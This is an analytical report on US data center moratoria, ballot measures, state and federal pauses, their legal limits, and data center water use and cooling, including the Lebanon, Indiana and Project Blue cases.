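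Other counts differ widely. The National League of Cities listed only 76 local governments in August, including some whose attempts had failed, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026). The League says its list is incomplete, and another tracker found nearly 40 in Georgia alone. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counted 222 communities with pauses in April, but included pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and batteries. The number rose over the year by any of these counts, but the exact figure depends on how thoroughly each researcher searched and what they included.

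Many of these pauses don't stop any projects when they are adopted. Guilford County, North Carolina, had no data center applications when it adopted one, and Pima County, Arizona, exempted projects already under way. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached neighboring towns, and Independence County, Arkansas, had no specific proposal when it adopted a pause that lasts through 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Superior, Wisconsin, adopted its pause after Google proposed a data center across the state line in Minnesota. Such pauses may keep later developers away, but counting them as stopped projects would be a mistake.

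SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data center construction site by site, found about 21 GW of projects in areas with a moratorium, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. It concluded that only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, were likely to be delayed, and it expected 38 GW to come online nationwide in 2027. The other projects in those areas were unlikely to be delayed because the pause didn't cover the site, didn't affect a permit the developer still needed, or didn't last long enough to matter. A one-year pause on permits would not delay the 500 MW campus in the earlier example, because the campus would still be waiting for power. The firm's audit left out a pause on environmental permits in Texas, which had a statewide effect.

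Bommarito found that Pennsylvania bars local moratoria, as does Virginia, which has the world's largest data center market. Elsewhere, several local governments have withdrawn or replaced their moratoria after developers sued, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026).

The three projects that SemiAnalysis expected to be late average nearly 800 MW each, so a pause can delay a large campus. The audit also covers only projects that analysts could identify, so it would miss a developer that saw the pause and never filed. Much of Data Center Watch's total comes from refusals and withdrawals outside the pauses, which the audit doesn't measure. The audit is therefore compatible with the $130 billion figure, since opponents can disrupt many early proposals without removing much capacity from a forecast that didn't depend on them.

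The energy research firm Rystad Energy reaches a similar conclusion in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). It expects pauses to delay about 1 GW nationwide unless Texas adopts a new one. Only 16 percent of the capacity it expects in 2027 and 2028 still needs approval, but slow construction will push nearly a third of that capacity past its planned year.

Forecasters disagree about how common delays are. In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate warned that power constraints, equipment shortages and opposition could delay up to half of the world's data center projects due that year, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). SemiAnalysis disputed such claims. Over six months, its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent,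 and its forecast for leased data centers by less than 5 percent. A sudden wave of cancellations among projects close to opening would probably have changed these forecasts more, but their stability doesn't prove that projects are on time, since the firm may have allowed for delays from the start.

Local opposition, such as a county's refusal to rezone land, could have more effect on data centers due in 2028 or later than on those due in 2027. About three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the twenty largest states is already under construction. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts that the United States will add 62.2 GW in 2028 and reports that builders haven't started on most of it.

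### Why people object

Polls consistently find that most Americans don't want a data center nearby. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 72 percent of voters would oppose one in their community (Thornton and Ford, *US midterms*, 2026). In July, it had found 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters against a local AI data center, with Republicans, Democrats and independents in agreement (Truth on the Market, *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, 2026). Ohio Northern University found a smaller majority, 55 percent of Ohio adults, and the Pew Research Center found that six in ten US adults would be uncomfortable with one in their area (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). Differences in wording and respondents probably explain some of the spread.

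Opponents give mainly local reasons. Data Center Watch's first report lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Keith Durkin, who directs the institute behind the Ohio poll, found that worries about electricity bills and the grid were about equally common in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door. Some campaigns object that developers choose Black and low-income communities that already have too much pollution. Egan compares the opposition to earlier fights over fracking, wind farms and power lines.

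Fear of AI itself plays some part. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that both the right and the left now argue against AI as well as data centers. A poll the day after the November election found that more than half of voters considered "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor in their vote, but it combined the two, so it doesn't measure how many were worried about AI. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she doesn't oppose AI in general.

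Some opponents will accept a project if the company pays for grid upgrades, builds farther from homes or uses less water, but those changes would not satisfy a voter who wants less AI. Most objections seem to be of the kind that money and better siting can reduce, so the opposition may be less durable than a 70 percent majority suggests, though distrust of developers makes any agreement harder to reach.

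### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ballotpedia counted 47 measures decided in all of 2026, 46 of which went against developers (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026). Other election-day totals are slightly higher, partly because trackers count different things. In Ohio, for example, WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) counts communities, while FOX 2 Detroit counts 21 restrictions. Wilmington voted on four rezonings, which would account for the difference.

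The margins were often wide. About 80 percent of Wilmington's voters rejected each rezoning, and nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, supported restrictions. Residents had started more than half of the measures, usually where they already had a project or the prospect of one to oppose, so these places are not a random sample of the country. The statewide poll in Ohio, which found 55 percent opposed, is a better guide to how an average Ohio town would vote.

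The measures also differ greatly in what they restrict and for how long. Many set a limit of 25 MW, which allows small inference sites but rules out any frontier training campus, since even the hypothetical 500 MW site is twenty times larger. Some last only 180 days, while one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Upper Sandusky, nearly 77 percent voted for a complete ban. A developer there had proposed a 150 MW gas plant to power a data center next door but hadn't yet found a company to build the data center.

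Projects that already have approval are harder to stop because state law often protects rights a developer has acquired under the old rules. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (2026) says the votes are unlikely to affect projects under way. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one town where developers won, about three quarters of voters rejected a measure that would have added a review for industrial projects. Applied Digital was already building a large campus there for Oracle, having started less than a month after residents learned of the plan in September 2025. A councilman had warned that if the measure passed, the company might try to take its land out of the town, along with the tax revenue.

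The votes may do more to change how officials behave. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centers by two to one and removed the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved a Meta project a year earlier. Meta may still be able to build if its approval is protected. In Warrenton, Virginia, every council member who had backed an Amazon data center had lost their seat by the end of 2024. Data Center Watch found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections, but a small-town commissioner about to vote on a rezoning still has reason to worry about being voted out.

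## State and federal moratoria and their legal limits

A developer blocked by a moratorium in one county can often build in the next. A statewide halt makes that harder, and a national one would leave only sites abroad. New York and Texas have stopped some approvals for large data centers since July 2026. Maine's legislature passed a halt that the governor vetoed, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national one. Each measure stops a different step, and that step largely determines which projects it would delay.

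| | New York | Maine | Texas | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive Order No. 62, July 2026 | Bill LD 307, April 2026 | Governor's directive, August 2026 | S. 4214, March 2026, and a House version |
| What stops | Discretionary state environmental permits | State and local approvals | Final approval to draw grid power | Construction and upgrades |
| Size threshold | 50 MW | 20 MW | 75 MW | None for AI "at scale"; over 20 MW for other dense or liquid-cooled sites |
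| Outside the halt | Complete applications; manufacturing, medical, education and research sites | Smaller sites | Smaller sites; sites with no grid connection | No listed exemptions |
| End | Completion of a state impact study | November 1, 2027 | Completion of ERCOT's checks | New federal safeguards and an express end to the halt |
| Status | In effect | Vetoed; override failed | In effect, with results due in December | Introduced, not passed |

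### New York's pause on environmental permits

New York Governor Kathy Hochul's July 14 order requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to put some data center permits on hold. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the hold covers discretionary permits for building or expanding data centers of 50 MW or more if the application was incomplete that day or arrived later. Towns can still grant their own approvals, as MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* notes, so a developer can seek a rezoning in the meantime.

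The pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Anderson Kill, however, describes a due date for the final study. Both accounts can be right if that date applies only to the study and the pause continues when the study is late.

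The order's exemption for research facilities probably wouldn't cover a commercial campus that trains frontier models, even if the company called it a research facility. According to MeriTalk, the exemption covers certain university facilities, the Empire AI research consortium, and sites for quantum computing or biomedical research.

The order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests in New York's connection queue as of May 2026, more than 8 GW of it from 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Like the Texas queue, this total probably includes many projects that nobody will build. A frontier training campus would easily exceed 50 MW, but two of the largest known AI sites are outside New York, in Tennessee and Indiana. Many of the recent applicants would have to wait more than a year for power anyway, so a one-year permit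 pause may not delay them much.

Hochul signed the order instead of a stricter bill that the legislature had passed in June. The bill's threshold is 20 MW, according to Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026). Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* says the bill would stop the environmental department from issuing any new permits to large data centers for a year, but would exempt those already under construction. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted that she would veto the bill by the end of the year.

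### How Maine's bill failed

Maine's legislature passed LD 307 in April 2026. The bill would have barred towns, state agencies and quasi-independent state bodies from accepting or approving applications for data centers of 20 MW or more, according to w.media's *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* (2026). Because it also covered towns, it would have stopped projects earlier than New York's order does.

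Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. She thought a moratorium was appropriate but objected that the final version made no exception for a project in the town of Jay that had strong local support, according to Budion (2026), in *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*. Five days later the House voted 72 to 65 to override her, short of the 92 votes needed for a two-thirds majority of those voting (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Mills signed a separate law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives, according to the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

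LD 307 would probably have held back little frontier training capacity, since the main dispute was over one project in a small town. The developer of the 500 MW campus in the earlier example could not have applied in Maine until late 2027, but would have had little reason to choose Maine.

### What Texas paused

A halt in Texas could matter much more for frontier training, because a quarter of planned US AI infrastructure is due to be built there, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

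On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before any of them moved forward. The announcement, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), set no deadline. Abbott also wanted each developer to report its tax breaks, power and water use, ownership, and steps to limit noise and other effects on neighbors.

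ERCOT applied the directive more narrowly than Abbott's wording suggests. It stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more the final approval to draw power, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). Factories and other large customers could still connect, and so could data centers between 25 and 75 MW. In April, ERCOT counted 157 data centers and mines in that range, with a total demand of about 8,766 MW. They average 56 MW, and most are too small for frontier training but large enough for inference.

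A campus with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). A 500 MW campus with its own gas plant and no link to the grid could avoid the August pause that would apply to the same campus on grid power.

The pause directly held up the 17 loads that were waiting only for final approval. Their peak demand would eventually reach 6.6 GW, but the immediate loss was smaller. ERCOT asked to keep projects due to start in the first half of 2027 in its quarterly stability studies during the audit, because projects left out of a study would have missed their start dates. The request covered up to 23 projects totaling about 8,800 MW. The commission agreed to let ERCOT continue processing large projects, according to Pillsbury (2026). BNEF's estimate of 49.8 GW of possible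 delay is much higher, presumably because it includes projects at earlier stages.

On September 21 Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits, which also affected campuses with their own gas plants. The state environmental agency resumed issuing permits in November, after ERCOT finished collecting information on community impacts, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX then received an air permit for a planned $24 billion data center. The separate grid pause lasts until ERCOT has checked which projects qualify for Batch Zero. ERCOT plans to file the results on December 10, and the commission is due to discuss them a week later.

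Even then, Texas may not return to normal, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised to halt all data center approvals until the legislature passes new protections. John Hall, who heads the Houston Advanced Research Center, told Texas Public Radio that extending the moratorium is largely within the governor's authority (*Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026). Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she doubts she can stop projects that already have approval.

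The Republican majority in the state Senate has its own bill, SB 338, which would set rules on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks from September 1, 2027. If the halt continued until then, it would last about 13 months in total and could delay campuses whose chips and grid equipment are ready. Texas probably has more of those campuses than New York or Maine.

Governors-elect in two other states may also pause data centers. Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia plans to do so by executive order, and Amy Acton of Ohio has called for a moratorium, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *China, America’s Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers*, which criticizes such pauses.

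### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The federal bill would stop construction itself, wherever the site gets its power. Its text, U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), defines an AI data center as the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common control. The site must also meet one of two tests:

- the owner, a tenant or anyone else uses it to develop or run AI models at scale
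- it can draw more than 20 MW, and its design either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid cooling

The first test has no size threshold, and the bill doesn't define "at scale." The second test applies regardless of what the computers do, so a developer could not escape it by calling a dense AI campus an ordinary cloud site, and it would also cover some scientific supercomputers. Connected sites count together, so splitting a campus into 19 MW buildings would not avoid the threshold.

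Construction and upgrades "may not commence or proceed" once the bill becomes law, so work on half-built campuses would have to stop. Existing data centers could keep training models. But the bill lists server racks among the equipment that makes up a data center and doesn't define an upgrade, so replacing old chips with new ones might be illegal. Frontier training would be limited to roughly the capacity already finished. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 38 GW of data centers in 2027, and a halt enacted early that year would block much of that.

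To end the halt, Congress would have to pass laws that ensure three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses.
- New data centers don't raise household bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of affected communities.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. These conditions would be hard to meet, since a law can require review of AI products more easily than it can ensure that nobody's utility bill rises. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them.

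The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. It would let the Secretary of Energy inspect sites and demand information, but it sets no fine for a company that keeps building.

Abbott and Hochul gave mostly local reasons for their pauses, such as the grid, water and air. The federal bill's sponsors share those concerns but also cite AI risk. Their findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, along with calls by Hinton and others to prohibit superintelligence.

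The Senate referred the AI Data Center Moratorium Act to its commerce committee in March. That month, the Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (carried by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

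### Who has the power to impose a pause

Local governments have only the powers their state gives them. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota expressly allow local moratoria, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), an article written mainly for developers. Elsewhere, a town may have to rely on its general power to protect health and safety, which courts interpret differently from state to state.

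In May 2026, Hill County, Texas, imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers in its unincorporated areas. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued in federal court, arguing that the county had no authority to halt construction and that the pause had made those rights worthless. The county repealed the moratorium and adopted an approval process instead. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) treats the repeal as support for the company's argument. That is plausible, but the county may also have wanted to avoid the cost of a trial, and the repeal does not establish that the moratorium was unlawful.

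The argument for the county is that it needs time to write rules before the first projects break ground. Texas counties seem to have more freedom when they review projects one at a time. In Hood County, two proposed data centers remained under review after a judge dismissed the developers' suit for automatic approval (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

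A 12-month moratorium in Logan County, Illinois, failed without a lawsuit when the local state's attorney declared it invalid, and officials prepared to consider a $5 billion data center (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

A local pause can also intrude on state powers. Eagan, Minnesota, paused large electrical service, and a developer argued in a June lawsuit that only the state utility commission may regulate electricity demand. Pennsylvania and Virginia bar local moratoria, so a developer challenging one there would not need an argument specific to electricity regulation.

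A state legislature isn't bound by the limits on local governments' powers, but a governor acting alone can direct agencies only within existing law. Texas regulators told lawmakers in August that they had no explicit authority over community impacts such as noise and water supply, and would rely on developers' voluntary statements, according to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). If ERCOT refused to connect a project on those grounds alone, the developer would have a good case against the refusal. A moratorium passed by the legislature, as in Maine, would be harder to challenge.

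### Procedure, length and outright bans

A government with the power to impose a moratorium can still lose in court if it uses that power incorrectly. It must give proper notice and follow open-meeting rules. In many states, it can suspend a zoning ordinance only by passing another ordinance, not a resolution. An emergency moratorium may also require evidence of an emergency. In September, a California court found that Imperial County had shown too little evidence of an immediate threat to justify one, according to *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026).

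Opponents had more success there with environmental law. Earlier that month, a judge overturned the county's approval of a data center of nearly a million square feet because the county had skipped a required environmental review. KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026) reports that county planners must effectively start over. The developer planned to challenge the ruling but was also preparing projects farther from homes, so part of the capacity may move to those sites.

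Courts often accept a pause of up to a year while officials write new rules, but they examine longer or open-ended ones more closely, according to Legal 500. The pause in Independence County, Arkansas, which runs through 2031, and permanent bans like the one voters passed in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, therefore seem more vulnerable than a six-month pause. Some states also prohibit exclusionary zoning, the use of zoning to keep out a lawful type of business altogether. A permanent ban would almost certainly fail on this ground, according to Legal 500. That seems too confident for every state, and a town could argue that its voters have the right to decide which industries suit it.

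### Projects already under way

A developer who has spent enough on a project under the old rules may have a vested right to finish it. In some states the right begins with a complete application, while in others the developer needs a permit and must have started building. If the 500 MW campus has a complete application but no foundations when a moratorium starts, it could go ahead in the first group of states but not the second. The difference matters to data center developers because they spend heavily on land, engineering and utility agreements before construction.

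A North Carolina judge exempted a developer from Chatham County's one-year moratorium, according to *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban* (Beck, 2026). The developer had spent $11 million planning a 750 MW cryptocurrency mining project, and the county adopted the moratorium after learning of the project.

Developers can also claim that a moratorium takes their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. A rule that permanently removes all of a property's economic value generally counts as a taking. For other rules, courts weigh the owner's loss, what the owner reasonably expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action. A developer's best argument is that a delay can destroy a project's value if its customer goes elsewhere. But land usually keeps some value during a short pause, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra*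 that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking. Developers would have stronger claims against the federal bill, because it has no end date and would stop half-built campuses.

Cases on takings and vested rights can take years, so developers often ask for an injunction to suspend the moratorium in the meantime. A judge in Springfield, Missouri, refused one in November because the developer had not shown irreparable harm, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026). A month earlier, plaintiffs connected to the same developer had won an injunction against Benton County's moratorium. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed another developer's suit partly because it was inconsistent about what property interest the developer held, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, but the developer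 can file again.

The rulings so far are too few, and depend too heavily on local facts, to predict how appeals courts will decide. None of the developers in these cases is a frontier AI company. A frontier company with several possible sites may find it faster to build elsewhere than to sue.

The Constitution also limits state rules that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily. A challenge to New York's order on these grounds looks weak, because the order treats local and out-of-state developers alike and states have long controlled land use and pollution. A developer could still argue that a halt in one state raises computing costs for customers in other states. Challengers could also cite the exemption for Empire AI, although a research consortium hardly competes with commercial data centers.

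### Federal land and federal permits

One way around a local refusal is to build on federal land. In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* directed agencies to make suitable federal sites available. The Department of Energy then selected four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. County zoning generally has little force on federal land, but some state environmental rules can still apply to private companies there. A developer who connected one of these sites to the local grid could also face the same wait for power as its neighbors.

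Congress could limit local governments' power to refuse data centers on private land, just as it limited their power to refuse cell towers in 1996. The 1996 law barred towns from prohibiting wireless service outright and required them to give written reasons for refusing a tower. The Trump administration has been more cautious about data centers. In December 2025, Trump asked his advisers to draft a law overriding many state AI laws, but told them to exempt state laws on data center infrastructure. The draft could still include general permitting reforms.

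A newer Senate proposal, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would make federal permits for energy projects easier to get, according to the Institute for Energy Research. It would also stop utilities from charging ordinary customers for the grid costs of new data centers of 20 MW or more. Easier federal permits could speed up construction of the power lines and plants that a data center campus needs, but they would not help a developer whose county refuses to rezone the land.

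## How much water data centers use and whether supply limits them

Developers can get around a refusal to supply water more easily than a refusal to rezone land, which can keep them off a site altogether. A data center can release its heat into the air without evaporating water if its owner spends more on electricity and equipment. Water is still one of the main reasons residents give for opposing data centers, and a shortage can delay a campus designed to cool by evaporation.

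### Evaporation, closed loops and dry cooling

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. A kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules as it evaporates at outdoor temperatures, and a megawatt-hour is 3,600 megajoules, so removing 1 MWh of heat takes

3,600 / 2.4 = 1,500 kg, or about 1.5 cubic meters of water

A 1 GW campus running at full power produces 24,000 MWh of heat a day. Removing all of it by evaporation would consume about 36,000 cubic meters of water, or 9.5 million US gallons. The hypothetical 500 MW campus would consume half as much.

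The campus would have to take in more water than it evaporates. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators drain off some of the concentrated water and replace it. If they let the minerals reach *C* times their original concentration, and the site evaporates *E*, it must take in

*W* = *E* × *C* / (*C* − 1)

With *C* at 4, the 1 GW campus withdraws a total of 12.7 million gallons of water a day from its source. It consumes 9.5 million of those gallons through evaporation, so they don't return to the source. Many published figures for water use aren't labeled as withdrawal or consumption.

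Most data centers evaporate far less than this. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes cooling in two stages. Air or a liquid carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger, and a second system then moves it outdoors. This second system can be a cooling tower, which evaporates water all year, or a dry cooler, a large radiator with fans. Some dry coolers also use water on hot days.

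The "closed loop" that companies often advertise refers only to the first stage. A 1 GW campus under construction in Lebanon, Indiana, will recirculate the same liquid through its servers and use no cooling water for most of the year. It has still reserved 8 million gallons a day for the hottest days, enough to evaporate away roughly half of its heat. Han and colleagues' figures for the main options are:

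| Second-stage cooling | Liters consumed per kWh of computing, yearly average | Busiest day compared with average day |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 1.1–1.6 | About 2 times |
| Dry coolers with water on hot days | 0.1–0.2 | 6 times or more |
| Dry coolers only | Close to 0 | – |

Dry cooling needs more electricity than evaporative cooling because a radiator can't cool a liquid below the temperature of the outside air, whereas evaporation can, especially where the air is dry. Of one company's two sites in Nevada, the one that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6.4 to 10.2 percent more electricity over a year for the same computing, and the gap is wider in summer. Technology companies claim that evaporative cooling lowers a site's electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent at the summer peak, although one of them made the claim about a Louisiana campus where it plans to use water.

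Newer AI chips should narrow the gap because they tolerate warmer coolant. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, reports in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) that Nvidia's Rubin systems can run on liquid at up to 113°F. A dry cooler can supply liquid at that temperature except in extreme heat. But Han and colleagues point out that air still carries away about a fifth of the heat in a liquid-cooled rack, and this air has to be cooler than the liquid.

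### National totals and individual sites

The most widely used national estimate, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025), is that data centers directly consumed 66 billion liters (17.4 billion gallons) of water in 2023. The estimate comes from a model rather than meter readings. The laboratory's newer report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), covers only electricity.

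Han and colleagues instead based their estimate on disclosures from twelve large operators. It covers US data centers that large technology companies run for themselves and those that rent space to tenants, but not smaller facilities such as companies' own server rooms. They estimate that these data centers withdrew 25 to 29 billion gallons of water in 2024 and consumed about three quarters of it. Those withdrawals equal 0.2 percent of what public water systems withdraw and less than 0.1 percent of what farms withdraw for irrigation.

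If these two types of data center don't become more water-efficient, they could withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons a year by 2030. The upper figure is about what Los Angeles, with 4 million residents, uses in a year. At that level, they would account for only 1.1 percent of withdrawals by public water systems but 7 percent of those systems' consumption, because homes and offices return most of their water through the sewers.

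On-site water consumption varies widely among operators, from 0.10 to 1.36 liters per kWh of computing across the five largest in Han and colleagues' data. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) cites a higher estimate of 1.8 liters per kWh for AI data centers. That seems too high for an average, since removing all the heat from a typical AI site by evaporation year-round would take slightly less water.

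Cooley and Shimabuku of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, also collected yearly figures for 65 individual sites around the world, mostly from Google's and Microsoft's reports. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons a day and the largest 3.9 million. An average large US office building withdraws 18,000 gallons a day and a hospital 74,000, according to a 2012 federal survey. Ninety-one percent of the sites used more water than a large office building, although the industry often cites a study from Virginia to say that most data centers use no more than that.

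Both claims may be accurate. Many data centers in northern Virginia use dry coolers, and the 65 sites are those that a few companies chose to disclose. The disclosures don't give each site's size or how much of its work is AI.

### Water used at power plants

Power plants consume water too, mostly for cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that generating electricity for US data centers consumed nearly 800 billion liters in 2023, or 4.52 liters per kWh. That is twelve times what the data centers consumed on site.

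ITIF objects that the laboratory counts evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which is very large in a few regions. The objection is reasonable, because a reservoir would lose most of that water whether or not a data center used the power. ITIF prefers a rate of about 1.8 liters per kWh, based on plants that run on steam, which would put the total at around 315 billion liters, still nearly five times the on-site figure. ITIF also notes that the laboratory left out companies' renewable energy contracts, but a company that buys enough wind and solar power to match its yearly use may still rely on gas plants at night.

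Switching from cooling towers to dry cooling saves water even after counting the water used to generate the extra electricity. If the switch raises electricity use by 6 to 10 percent, power plants consume an extra 0.1 to 0.5 liters per kWh of computing, while the site saves at least 1.1 liters. The plants may also consume water from another river basin, which can help a town with limited supply but doesn't always help the region. According to Facilities Dive's summary of a report by the nonprofit Ceres, data center growth could raise water stress in Phoenix by as much as 32 percent, and electricity accounts for most of data centers' water use.

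### Why estimates per query differ

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that GPT-3 consumed a half-liter bottle of water for every 10 to 50 responses, or 10 to 50 milliliters each. In 2025 Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini model at 0.26 milliliters. The water for a query depends on the energy it uses, *e*, and on the water consumed per unit of energy at the site and at the power plant:

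water per query = *e* × (*w*<sub>site</sub> + *w*<sub>plant</sub>)

Google counted only the water used on site. Its median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, so adding the laboratory's figure of 4.52 liters per kWh for power plants would bring the total to about 1.3 milliliters, five times Google's figure. Most of the remaining gap with the Riverside estimate comes from energy, because that estimate assumed about 4 watt-hours per response, based on an older model and older chips. Google's median is also a poor guide to long tasks, which can use many times more energy than a short question.

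A town can't tell from these figures alone whether it can supply a data center, because it also needs to know the most water the site would use in a single day.

### Demand on the hottest day

A utility has to size its treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand. Most customers use 1.5 to 2.5 times their average on that day. Han and colleagues found that the ratio for data centers is usually between 3 and 10, because many use most of their water during a few hot weeks. For one planned site in Wisconsin, the expected average is 23,000 gallons a day but the request was for 700,000, a ratio of 30. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) identifies the site as a Microsoft facility.

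A company can cut its yearly water use by much more than it reduces the burden on the local water system. According to Han and colleagues' figures, replacing cooling towers with dry coolers that use water only on hot days cuts yearly consumption by almost 90 percent, but the water capacity reserved for 100 MW of computing falls by only 60 percent, from 2.5 million gallons a day to 1 million. The 2.5 million figure looks high, because removing all the heat by evaporation would require withdrawing only about 1.3 million gallons a day. It includes a safety margin, although some coolers in hot, dry places also use extra water to chill the incoming air.

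A 500 MW campus with about 400 MW of computing would need to reserve 4 million gallons of water a day, at 1 million gallons per 100 MW of computing. In the most recent federal survey, from 2006, only water systems serving more than half a million people had that much spare capacity on average. Han and colleagues think the situation is similar or worse now.

The developer could easily pay for an expansion. New water capacity costs $10–40 million per million gallons a day, so the expansion would cost $40–160 million, less than 1 percent of the campus's $18 billion cost. Construction time is a bigger problem. The water project that will serve the campus in Lebanon, Indiana, will take about six years, and Han and colleagues think the campus may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031.

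Lebanon is the strongest example of water supply limiting a site large enough for frontier training, but even there the shortage should matter only on hot days. Until the water arrives, the owner could install more chillers, if the grid can power them, or slow some of the computing on those days.

### Project Blue's redesign

Project Blue is a 290-acre data center campus southeast of Tucson, Arizona. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, originally wanted the city to annex the land and supply it with water, which would eventually have been treated wastewater. Residents objected to the project's use of water and electricity in a desert, and in August 2025 the city council unanimously refused.

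Amazon, the expected customer, pulled out late that year, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Tucson cuts off water for Project Blue, demands payback*. Beale continued without the city. In December it agreed with Pima County to cool the site with air and a closed loop, and in January 2026 it received state permits for two wells. The Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site* reports that filling the loop will take 1 to 3 million gallons. Beale then expects to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day for kitchens, bathrooms and safety needs, about as much as the average large office building.

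The permits allow much more, up to 31.4 million gallons a year (about 86,000 a day), but even that is below the median in Cooley and Shimabuku's data.

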